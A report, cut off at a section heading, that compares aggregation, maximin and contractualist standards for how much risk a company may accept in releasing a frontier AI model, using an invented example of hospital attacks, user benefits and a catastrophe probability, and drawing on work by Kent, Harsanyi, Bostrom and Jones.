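# Acceptable risk in releasing frontier AI models: maximin, aggregation and contractualism

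## The release decision and the example used throughout

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, so which models qualify changes as the field advances. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, but newer models have since overtaken all three. To release a frontier model is to make it available outside the company that developed it. The same release may help a chemist find a drug and help a criminal break into a hospital's network. The people who benefit may not be the people who are harmed, and few of them had any say in the decision. Moral philosophers have several theories about when one party may impose a risk on others, and safety regulators have their own rules. These theories and rules set different limits on acceptable risk.

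### What a company decides

A company can release a model by selling public access while keeping the model on its own computers, by giving access only to users it has selected, or by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. Companies also combine these approaches. In September 2026 Anthropic made its model Claude Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Release decisions can also change quickly. Anthropic had at first judged a Mythos-class model too disruptive for any existing safeguard and let only a handful of organisations use it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months later the company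 released a public version with safeguards against hacking infrastructure and against sensitive questions in biology.

The form of release matters because it changes how many people can attempt something harmful. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the harm from each route of misuse with a simple product:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

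Anterola and colleagues add up the harm from each route, subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, and multiply the result by a factor for exposure. Public access through the company's own interface has a factor of 1. Restricted access has a lower factor, and downloadable weights can have a higher one, since anyone who holds them can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety features. The structure is sensible, but nobody has measured the factors well. Anterola and colleagues chose their values for illustration, and they rate the evidence on how much each form of release changes the danger as the weakest part of their model.

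### Why some risk always remains

Safety engineers distinguish inherent risk, which exists before any safeguards, from residual risk, which remains after all of them are in place. Frontier models carry considerable residual risk. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) review the main safeguards and find weaknesses in each. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, but filtering is imperfect. They can train a finished model to "unlearn" a harmful skill, but a determined user can often restore it with further training or a clever prompt. Testers who attack a model before release regularly miss failures that are found later. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on commercially deployed models from seven companies.

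Someone eventually has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that a frontier model is safe, borrows the term "risk owner" from older industries for whoever makes that decision. Whether a developer has any right to accept a risk that falls on everybody else is a separate question.

Withholding the model does not eliminate risk either. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), published by Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), points out that there is no such thing as "nil risk", because a person who avoids one danger takes up another. If a model would have prevented some deaths, those deaths still happen when the company withholds it. The sensible comparison is therefore between the world with the release and the world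 without it.

That difference is usually called marginal risk, the risk a release adds to a chosen baseline. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also point out that nobody has settled what the baseline should be. It could be a world without AI, or the present world with the models already available, which might or might not include the company's own earlier models. The choice matters because if every developer measures its new model against its rivals' latest, each increase can look small while the total risk keeps rising.

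### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that someone will accept. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, and a model that crosses it must have extra safeguards or stay unreleased. It stands in for risk, on the reasoning that a model unable to help with a cyberattack cannot add much to the danger of one.

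A model's risk can change while its capability stays the same. Suppose a model is good at finding flaws in hospital software. If the hospitals repair their systems, the risk falls, though it would rise again if more criminals wanted to misuse the model. Risk depends on the model's capability, on the number, skill and willingness of the people who would misuse it, and on the state of society's defences.

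A risk threshold thus addresses harm, which is what people care about. Its weakness is that someone has to estimate the risk. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the 166 experts surveyed generally agreed that reliable methods for doing so are lacking. Anterola and colleagues had the same problem. They could derive a rough figure for cyberattacks, but found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons.

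Koessler and colleagues propose that a company or regulator first set a risk threshold, the level of risk it will not exceed. It then models the steps from a capability to a harm to work out the level of capability at which the risk would pass that limit. This level becomes the capability threshold, and testers check new models against it. Most developers have so far skipped the first step. Their published frameworks, which sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024, consist largely of commitments to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a given capability, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments. Setting a capability threshold without a risk threshold still implies accepting some level of risk, but nobody has stated or defended that level.

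Any risk threshold must also specify a time period and a geographical area. Aviation uses flight-hours and nuclear power uses reactor-years. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest twelve months, with no geographical boundary because a company's customers and an attacker's targets may be anywhere. But building a biological weapon can take several years, so a twelve-month count would leave out an attack that a release made possible but that happened later.

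### Whose risk, and how much

Regulators usually set separate limits for individual and societal risk. Individual risk is the chance that a given person dies or suffers serious harm, usually per year. HSE imagines each neighbour of a plant asking about this risk: "what is the risk to me and to my family?" Societal risk is the chance that a single event harms many people at once. HSE kept the distinction in its later guide, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which uses "societal risk" for multiple deaths in a single event. People tend to take one accident that kills a thousand more seriously than a thousand accidents that each kill one. According to HSE, this is because a large accident also disrupts a region, spreads fear and raises the question of who was responsible.

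Neither figure means much unless we know which people it describes. HSE gives the example of hang-gliding, where a national average of one death in twenty million is useless because almost nobody in the population hang-glides. Totals have the same problem, since the same total risk can be distributed very differently. Ten expected deaths may consist of a 1 in 100 million risk for each of a billion people, a 1 in 100,000 risk for each of a million, or a 1 in 10 risk for each of a hundred.

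The people who benefit from a risky activity may not be the people it endangers. A dam endangers the people who live below it and supplies people much further away. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, concentrates on cases of this kind, such as the risk air travel poses to people who live under the flight paths and never fly. In the pure form of the case, one group gets all the benefit and the other faces only the danger. Endörfer admits that real cases are seldom this simple, but the need to justify the risk to the losers is clearest in the pure ones.

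### Three theories and two standpoints

Aggregation means adding the gains and losses of different people into one total. When outcomes are uncertain, each gain or loss counts in proportion to its probability, so a 1% chance of a thousand deaths counts the same as ten certain deaths.

Maximin is a cautious rule for choosing between options. In the version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, one chooses the option whose worst outcome is better than that of any other. In a second version, based on people instead of outcomes, one chooses the option under which the worst-off person fares best.

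The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, which holds that an act is right if one can justify it to each person by principles that no one could reasonably reject. A person's reason for objecting is called a complaint, and its strength depends on what that person stands to lose. Contractualists compare one person's complaint with another's and never add complaints together. In Endörfer's example, it is wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because none of them has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

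That comparison is easy when everyone knows who will lose what. Under risk, the result can depend on when one measures the complaints. An ex ante judgment considers each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed, while an ex post judgment considers the harms people would suffer in the outcomes that might occur. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen (2019) discusses a case from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau in which the two approaches give opposite results. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one hidden mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. The only person able to clear the mine would catch pneumonia doing so, and the explosion would harm its victim ten times as much as the pneumonia would harm the rescuer. Ex ante, each labourer faces a 1% chance of the injury, which is equivalent to a tenth of the harm from pneumonia, so the rescuer has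 the stronger complaint. Ex post, one labourer will suffer the whole injury, and that person's complaint is ten times as strong as the rescuer's.

The choice of standpoint reverses the answer for contractualists, but it makes no difference here for simple aggregation, because a hundred 1% chances of injury add up to one injury either way.

### The example release

This report compares the theories by applying them all to one hypothetical case. A company has put every available safeguard in place and is deciding whether to release a frontier model. The figures below cover one year and show what changes if the company releases the model instead of withholding it.

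| Group | Number of people | Change in each person's chance of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users who depend on poorly defended hospitals and water systems | 1 million | up by 1 in 100,000 | 10 more |
| Users of the model | 1 billion | down by 1 in 10 million | 100 fewer |
| Everyone alive, through a global catastrophe | 8 billion | up by an unknown chance, p | 8 billion × p more |

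These numbers are inventions. They describe no actual model, and their only purpose is to pull the theories apart.

The first line comes from a 1% chance that someone uses the model to attack the hospitals and water systems and kills 1,000 of the million people who rely on them. That is 10 expected deaths, or a risk of 1 in 100,000 for each of those people. In any given year, there is a 99% chance that the attack kills nobody and a 1% chance that it kills 1,000 people at once, so the example involves societal risk as well as individual risk. Averaging also obscures who is at risk, much as in the case of hang-gliding. Averaged over the world's population, the added risk is 1 in 800 million per person, which is not anyone's actual risk.

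On the second line the gains are tiny and very widely shared. Better medical advice or earlier warnings of danger might produce them. HSE puts the yearly chance of being killed by lightning at 1 in 10 million, so each user gains about as much as they would if that risk were removed. Each non-user's added risk is a hundred times as large, or ten times HSE's figure for the yearly risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home. In total, the users' expected gain is ten times the non-users' expected loss, but the non-users get nothing from the model.

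The example counts only deaths. A real release would also bring injuries, profits, lost jobs and scientific discoveries, which anyone judging it would have to weigh against one another. Using a single kind of harm and benefit avoids that difficulty, so any disagreement between the theories about the first two lines is about how to treat people, not about what a discovery is worth.

The last line stands for a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI systems, that would kill users and non-users alike. The chance p has no value because in practice nobody knows how to supply one. There are no past cases to count, and estimates are least reliable for very unlikely, very large events. Small differences in p greatly change the total. The catastrophe adds one expected death to the year if p is 1 in 8 billion, and 8,000 if p is 1 in a million.

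## Aggregation: release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms

Under the simplest form of aggregation, a company should release a model if the expected benefits, added up over everyone, exceed the expected harms. This rule sets no fixed limit on risk, so it allows a large risk for a large enough benefit and forbids even a tiny risk that brings no benefit. Writers who apply this kind of reasoning to human extinction have put the highest acceptable risk anywhere from far below one in a million billion to 97%. Most of that gap comes from differences over which benefits count, how much each is worth, and whether to include people who do not yet exist.

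### Why add at all

The basic argument is that everyone's life matters equally. In the example release, the model prevents 100 expected deaths among users and causes ten among non-users. Each of the hundred has as much to lose as each of the ten. A company that withholds the model to protect the ten lets more people die, and it can hardly defend this by claiming that the users' lives matter less.

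The economist John Harsanyi gave the idea a firmer basis. In *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953), Harsanyi imagined someone choosing between societies with an equal chance of turning out to be anyone in them. If the n people in a society have utilities u₁ to uₙ, where utility measures how good an outcome is for a person, the chooser's expected utility is

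(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) ÷ n

If someone has an equal chance of being anyone in a society, their expected utility is the society's average utility, so a rational and self-interested chooser picks the society with the highest average. When the number of people is the same either way, that society also has the highest total. In the example release, if there is no risk of a global catastrophe, someone with an equal chance of being any of the 8 billion people alive would be safer with the model released, by about 1 chance in 89 million. They would choose release even though they might turn out to be a patient in one of the vulnerable hospitals. Harsanyi later used the same reasoning to attack maximin.

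A theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955 does without the imaginary choice. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between risky prospects obey the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk.
2. The preferences of whoever judges on society's behalf obey the same axioms.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, the social judge is indifferent as well.

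It follows that the social judge must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities, a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ. To see roughly why, consider a coin toss between two outcomes. The first premise implies that the toss gives each person a utility halfway between what the two outcomes would give, and the second implies that the toss's social value is also halfway between theirs. The third implies that social value depends only on individual utilities. So whenever everyone's utility moves halfway from one level to another, social value must move halfway too. The same holds for every other mixture, and only a weighted sum has this property.

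To show that the weights are equal, Harsanyi had to add to the theorem a premise of impartiality and some way to compare one person's utility with another's. The theorem is still striking because its premises look modest and none of them refers to adding up people's utilities.

Governments make a version of this calculation when they compare the costs and benefits of a regulation. To compare deaths with dollars, economists look at what people will pay to reduce small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) gives about $10 million as a typical American figure. A project passes the usual test if the winners could afford to compensate the losers, even if they never do. This method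 can count people unequally, because rich people will pay more than poor people for the same reduction in risk. Agencies usually avoid this by using one value for everyone.

### The sum for the example release

If p, the added chance of a global catastrophe, is zero, the release saves an expected 100 − 10 = 90 lives on balance, so an aggregator releases the model. Expected deaths would exceed expected lives saved only if the chance of a deadly attack on the hospitals and water systems were above 10%, ten times the figure in the example.

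There is far less room for error about the catastrophe. The release breaks even when

8 billion × p = 90

so p must stay below about 1.1 in 100 million. In general, the highest tolerable p is the number of lives the release saves on balance, divided by the number of people the catastrophe would kill. A model that saved a million lives a year, perhaps by speeding up vaccine development, could carry a p of about 1 in 8,000 and still break even. An aggregator therefore cannot name an acceptable chance of catastrophe without first knowing how useful the model is.

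An aggregator should choose the best option available, so passing the break-even test is also not enough. Suppose that if the company waited a month, the hospitals and water systems could repair their software and remove the danger to them completely. The delay would give up a twelfth of the year's benefit, about eight lives saved, but avoid all ten expected deaths from an attack. The net saving would rise from 90 lives to almost 92.

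### A tiny probability multiplied by everyone alive

Physicists faced a similar calculation before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started operating at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that the collider might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would fuse with ordinary matter in a runaway reaction until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists pointed out that cosmic rays cause comparable collisions in nature and have not destroyed the Moon or the stars, and they used this to calculate upper bounds on the danger. One group put the chance of a rapid catastrophe below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life and described the bound as safe and stringent.

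Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The other group's weakest bound, 1 in 100,000, allowed 60,000. Kent thought no one would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, and concluded that the bound alone could not justify the experiment. Anyone who accepts expected deaths as a measure of harm has to multiply the probability by the world's population, though the head of a panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, thought it "absurd" to do so.

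An obvious objection is that Kent counts the risk of the research but not its benefits. He partly accepts this, but replies that the judgment about 120 certain deaths already takes the benefits into account, since people would not accept those deaths for the sake of the collider even knowing what it was for. This seems right, although it makes the argument depend on a guess about what people would accept.

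The 120 deaths are also an upper bound. The true risk is zero if current physics is correct. Under Kent's test, a bound is low enough only if we would go ahead even if the risk were that high. This is more cautious than expected-value reasoning, which uses a best estimate. In the example release, a company that could show only that p was below 2 in 100 million would fail Kent's test, because expected deaths could be as high as 160, against 90 lives saved. An aggregator would still release the model if the company's best estimate of p were a hundred times lower than that bound.

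Kent also calculated a limit on extinction risk consistent with British policy on radioactive waste. Regulators wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of accidents that might typically kill about five people until it fell below one in a million per year. This equals five millionths of an expected death per year. Dividing by the six billion people extinction would kill gives a limit of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Kent argues that the acceptable risk should be far below even this, because a community should be averse to very large losses.

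For an aggregator, this second argument is much weaker than the first. The example release would fail the radiation standard even if extinction were ignored, because its ten expected deaths from an attack are about two million times what the standard allows. Road transport would fail too. The waste policy protects a small group of people who live near a site and may get little from it. It was not an estimate of how many deaths are acceptable from a useful technology, and treating it as one leaves out the benefits that an aggregator must count.

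Others at the time proposed comparing the collider's risk with natural risks. The chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity is perhaps one in a billion per year, so a smaller artificial risk might seem acceptable. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by noting how many die of natural causes. An aggregator should agree with him, because the asteroid risk is the same whether or not the experiment runs, so it doesn't affect whether the experiment's expected benefits exceed its expected harms.

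The best-known limit on extinction risk comes from the first atomic bomb test. Beforehand, scientists considered whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, three in a million corresponds to some 7,000 expected deaths, which an aggregator might well have accepted to shorten the war. But Kent could find no calculation behind the figure. In their own analysis, the project's scientists argued that the reaction was not a reasonable possibility and gave no probability. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the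 number up and that it was far too large. Compton's figure is evidence of the risk one official was prepared to run, and of how easily people can mistake a made-up number for a calculated one.

### When the benefit is a much longer life

These limits are tiny because the benefits are small compared with the lives of everyone on Earth. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a benefit on the same scale as the loss. He asks what risk of killing everyone would be worth taking to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) if all that mattered was the life expectancy of people alive today. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

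Bostrom assumes that people have on average 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he supposes that new medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67%.

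A company cannot use the 97% figure to defend an ordinary release. The figure would apply only if the company's model itself brought about the extra 1,360 years or made them much more likely, but the model in the example release lowers each user's yearly chance of death by just 1 in 10 million.

Bostrom's first calculation also assumes a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research can reduce the danger, there is a third option, which is to wait. Waiting costs lives, because in his model 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime, but it makes the eventual launch safer. Rearranging his equation for the best launch date gives the level of risk at which waiting should stop:

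risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (0.0007), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The formula gives 97% again only if safety work achieves nothing, which makes r zero. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should wait until the risk has fallen to 19%. If it halves the risk every year, the threshold is 3.4%.

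The waits are mostly short. For an initial risk of 50%, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives an optimal wait of 9.4 years if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, and 3.9 years if it halves the risk each year. In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once researchers can study the finished system. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the best plan is to decide when to launch based on the results.

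Other assumptions can lower the limit considerably. Many economists discount the future, counting a benefit as worth less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3% a year, most of the 1,400 years count for almost nothing, and by the same arithmetic the limit for launching now or never drops from 97% to about 44%. Bostrom also allows that a person's thousandth year may be worth less to them than their fiftieth, using a modest estimate from health economics. Without discounting, that adjustment lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93%.

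Bostrom concludes that his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself. He leaves out future generations and more exotic considerations such as the moral status of digital minds, and he assumes that someone can choose the launch date. In practice, he says, a badly designed pause might push development into secret programmes or less cooperative countries, or become permanent. When critics took the 97% figure as a level of risk he found acceptable, Bostrom answered that it is only the level below which launching raises life expectancy under the stated assumptions.

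The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that this is not what people want. He suggests that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would not answer 95% or even 1%. He gives no survey evidence, and people might refuse simply because they doubt they would live that long. But his objection shows that an aggregator must choose between adding up how well people's lives go and adding up how far their own preferences are satisfied. Anyone who uses the first measure to justify a gamble that most people would refuse is overruling them for their own good, which Häggström calls a kind of paternalism.

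### When the benefit is greater wealth

Advanced AI might also make people much richer. How much extinction risk that justifies depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure by the curvature of utility. At a curvature of 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. Above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of income can lift it past.

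In Jones's first model, each year of running AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Judging by the value of a statistical life, a year of life for an ordinary American is worth about six years of consumption. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should keep running AI. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. Society should stop when it is worth ten, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

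Curvature determines how soon that happens. At a curvature of 1, the stopping point comes after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the cumulative chance of extinction is about one in three. At a curvature of 2, it comes after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the cumulative risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost is already 12% of consumption at the start, and AI of this kind should never run.

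Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start. Growiec and Prettner (2026) make a similar calculation in *The Economics of p(doom)*. The table shows the highest one-off chance of extinction worth accepting under each model.

| Curvature of utility | Jones: growth rises from 2% to 10% | Jones: death rate also halves | Growiec and Prettner: growth rises from 1.75% to 30% |
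|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | not given | not given | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | not given |

In both studies, the limit on acceptable risk falls sharply once utility has a ceiling. Jones finds that even infinite consumption, starting immediately, would justify a risk of only 7% at a curvature of 2, because people who are already comfortable are fairly close to the ceiling. Longer life can justify more risk because it reduces the risk of dying, as does a lower chance of extinction. This is why the limits rise so sharply when AI also halves the death rate, and why Bostrom's are so high.

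At a curvature of 2, however, Growiec and Prettner's limit is thousands of times lower than Jones's, even though they assume much faster growth. This is because they treat life as having no value at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would put it at roughly a dollar a year. At a curvature of 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, so almost nothing could be worth a risk to life. Jones uses a figure of six years, based on what people pay for safety, which makes his limits of a few per cent more believable for a gain in wealth alone. Growiec and Prettner's broader finding, that more curvature means much less tolerance for extinction, does not depend on where they set that minimum.

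### Whether future people count

The example release and Bostrom's model count only people who are alive now, but extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Kent roughly estimates that there would be 10¹⁷ future people, ten million times as many as are alive today, assuming that ten billion people at a time live for a hundred years each until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years. Including them lowers his limit from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² per year. In the example release, the break-even p would fall from 1.1 in 100 million to about one in a million billion.

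Counting future people also changes the best time to launch superintelligence. The main harm from waiting becomes the yearly chance that something else causes extinction first, rather than the 2.5% of people who die each year, because ordinary deaths do not end humanity. Bostrom mentions a model of this kind by Damon Binder, and his own 2003 work, which found that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Growiec and Prettner report, puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at about one in six, including ten percentage points from AI. The other risks come to a little under 0.1% a year. If safety work cuts the danger from AI by 10% a year and these other risks are 0.1% a year, the best time to launch is when the danger from AI has fallen to about 1%, compared with 19% when only people now alive count.

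Häggström finds it strange that Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make the distant future a moral concern, leaves it out here. He does not think that admitting the omission makes it harmless, since a policymaker may still act on the incomplete analysis. In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom said that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and spend far more on the present population than on protecting later ones. That may be true, but it does not show that these priorities are ethically right, and there are exceptions. The British policy on radioactive waste that Kent cites requires at least as much protection for people in the future as for people today.

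It is harder to say whether someone who never exists has lost anything. Kent believes future lives should count but concedes that it is difficult to say who bears the loss. Harsanyi's equal-chance argument does not help, because nobody has a chance of being a person who never exists. It also supports maximizing average well-being, which may not maximize the total when the number of people can change. An aggregator who cares about the total has a reason to want more people even if their lives are barely worth living, while one who cares about the average does not.

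The discount rate can determine whether the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. With a curvature of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, Growiec and Prettner find that a social planner would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 196 years after AI took over. At a 3% discount rate, everything that would have happened after those 196 years counts for only about 0.3% of its full value. It is hard to see why a person's life should matter less simply because it comes later, though economists have other reasons for discounting, such as the chance that something else ends humanity first.

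Caring more about the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. Jones finds that with a curvature of 2 and infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate cuts the acceptable chance of extinction from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%. Longer lives would benefit every later generation, and in his model they make the population grow faster for ever. The effect depends on whether the benefit lasts as long as the loss. The benefits in the example release last a year, so including future people makes the case for release much weaker. A model that permanently reduced the chance of extinction from other causes might pass the test easily.

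### Very small probabilities

If we would lose 10¹⁷ lives in a catastrophe, even a one-in-a-million-billion chance of it outweighs 90 lives saved. No safety test could show that a model's risk is below that level. Someone could also claim that the model has a slightly larger chance of preventing a catastrophe than of causing one. The decision would then depend on the difference between two guesses, and the figures for hospitals and users, which people know something about, would hardly matter.

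One response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed treating anything less likely than 1 in 10,000 as impossible, because a healthy man of 56 had about that chance of dying within a day and did not worry about it. This is sensible enough for one person's affairs, but for a danger that would kill everyone, it would mean ignoring up to 800,000 expected deaths.

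A lower cut-off would instead let small risks add up across releases. Suppose each company ignores any chance of catastrophe below one in a million. After a thousand releases, each just under the limit, the combined risk is nearly one in a thousand, or about 8 million expected deaths. To prevent this, the cut-off would have to apply to the whole series of releases, and someone would have to decide which releases to count. It is more defensible for an aggregator to include small probabilities of both benefit and harm, and to demand better evidence for them. This preserves the theory but leaves the company without a usable value of p.

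### One catastrophe or many separate deaths

Suppose a town of 1,000 people faces one of two dangers. The first is a 1% chance of an accident that kills everyone. The second is certain to kill exactly ten people, chosen at random. Either way, each resident has a 1% chance of dying. If the residents care only about their own survival, they will be indifferent between the two dangers, and by Harsanyi's third premise society must be indifferent too.

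Many people think the first danger is worse, and an aggregator can count the wider disruption and fear that HSE described. But an aggregator cannot treat a thousand deaths at once as worse than a thousand separate deaths merely because they happen together. Kent does treat them as worse, and calls this a standard principle of risk analysis. On his view, a society that dislikes large accidents enough might choose eleven certain deaths over the 1% chance of a thousand, even though this would raise every resident's risk from 1% to 1.1%.

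The case for a special aversion is much stronger for extinction, because nobody would be left to continue. Jones acknowledges that his model treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. Many people would not, and he notes that accounting for this could lower his limits. Bostrom notes that his x could stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. On that reading, his first calculation would justify killing 97% of people to give the other 3% an average of 1,400 years each. Critics found this monstrous. They added that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because it could leave no survivors.

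Bostrom replied that killing people at random might differ morally from allowing a technology to proceed, even if the outcomes were the same. He also said that some people object to very unequal outcomes as well as to unequal chances. Both points are reasonable, but someone who judges only by the total of benefits and harms cannot make either of them.

### Who bears the loss

The total also doesn't depend on who bears the harms or receives the benefits. Suppose the example release exposed a thousand people to a 9% chance of death each. It would cause 90 expected deaths and prevent 100, so if p were zero, an aggregator would still approve it. Each of the thousand would face an added risk 900,000 times as large as the reduction in risk for each user.

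Harsanyi would answer that someone with an equal chance of being any of those people would choose the release, because it makes them slightly safer overall. That is true, but nobody is in that position. The thousand may know who they are, and telling them that they would have agreed if they had known less is a weak justification.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised a related objection to the second premise of the 1955 theorem. In a simple version, two patients equally need the only dose of a medicine. If it makes no difference to society which of them gets it, the axioms of expected utility imply that it also makes no difference whether a doctor picks one outright or tosses a coin. Most people would say the coin toss is fairer. A defender of aggregation can count unfair treatment as a further harm to the person who suffers it, but the more such harms the sum includes, the less guidance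 the theorem gives.

People also differ in how much they stand to gain from a gamble. Bostrom points out that the old and the ill have the most to gain from an early launch of superintelligence, while the young and comfortable would do better to wait. He argues that giving priority to the worse off would favour launching sooner. Jones expects poor people to accept more risk than rich people for the same growth. Adding up everyone's interests produces a single launch date or risk limit, so some people will face a risk that is bad for them by their own reckoning. An aggregator who finds this troubling can give more weight to people who are badly off, but can then no longer count equal gains equally.

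## Maximin: guard against the worst case or protect the worst off

An aggregator who wants to help people who are badly off can count their gains more heavily. Maximin is the extreme version of this approach. The name covers two rules, one that considers only the worst possible outcome and one that considers only the worst-off person. The first usually forbids the example release if the model might cause human extinction, but the second may require the same release if the worst-off people are ill and the model would help them.

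### How the two rules are related

The philosopher John Rawls connected the two ideas in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles for their society's basic institutions from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or social position. Harsanyi's chooser, in a similar situation, assumes an equal chance of being anyone and picks the society with the highest average utility. Rawls's choosers use maximin instead. Each reasons as if sure to be the worst-off person, so they agree on institutions that make that person's position as good as it can be. Rawls called this the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the least well off.

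Someone can accept either rule without the other. An engineer who designs a bridge for the worst conceivable storm is guarding against the worst case and need not care who is worst off. A doctor who always treats the sickest patient first is giving priority to the worst off, even if nothing about the patients is uncertain. Rawls later gave a different defence of the difference principle, based on the idea that citizens should deal with one another on terms of reciprocity. Otsuka (2025) writes in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that this later defence has received surprisingly little attention. Rawls also meant the difference principle for the basic institutions of a society, so applying it to one company's product goes beyond what he intended.

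### The worst outcome of the example release

The table shows how many deaths the release would add or prevent in a year, depending on what happens. It treats the users' expected gain of 100 lives as certain.

| | Nothing goes wrong | Attack on hospitals and water systems | Global catastrophe caused by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 fewer deaths | 900 more deaths | everyone dies |
| Withhold | no change | no change | no change |

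The worst outcome of releasing the model is that everyone dies, and the worst outcome of withholding it is that things stay as they are. Maximin therefore requires withholding the model. The size of p makes no difference, because a chance of one in a trillion counts against release as much as a chance of one in ten. The benefits make no difference either, even if the model would save a million lives. If p were zero, the worst outcome of release would be the attack, with 900 more deaths, and maximin would still require withholding a model that an aggregator would release.

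This verdict assumes that withholding the model carries no risk of extinction. But an asteroid might hit the Earth, or another company's model might cause the catastrophe. If everyone might die either way, the worst outcomes are equally bad, and maximin ranks releasing and withholding equally. This holds even if releasing the model raises the chance of extinction from one in a billion to one in two. Some remote route to extinction almost always exists, so anyone who wants a verdict from maximin first has to exclude the far-fetched ones, which takes a rough judgment of how likely they are.

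A related rule, minimax regret, gives some weight to lost benefits. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, the regret of an outcome is the gap between it and the best result that another choice would have brought in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. In the example, the maximum regret is 8 billion lives for releasing the model and 100 for withholding it, so this rule also favors withholding. But if there might be a pandemic that only this model could stop, the maximum regret of withholding might also be 8 billion lives, and the options would tie again.

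### The flight to Chicago

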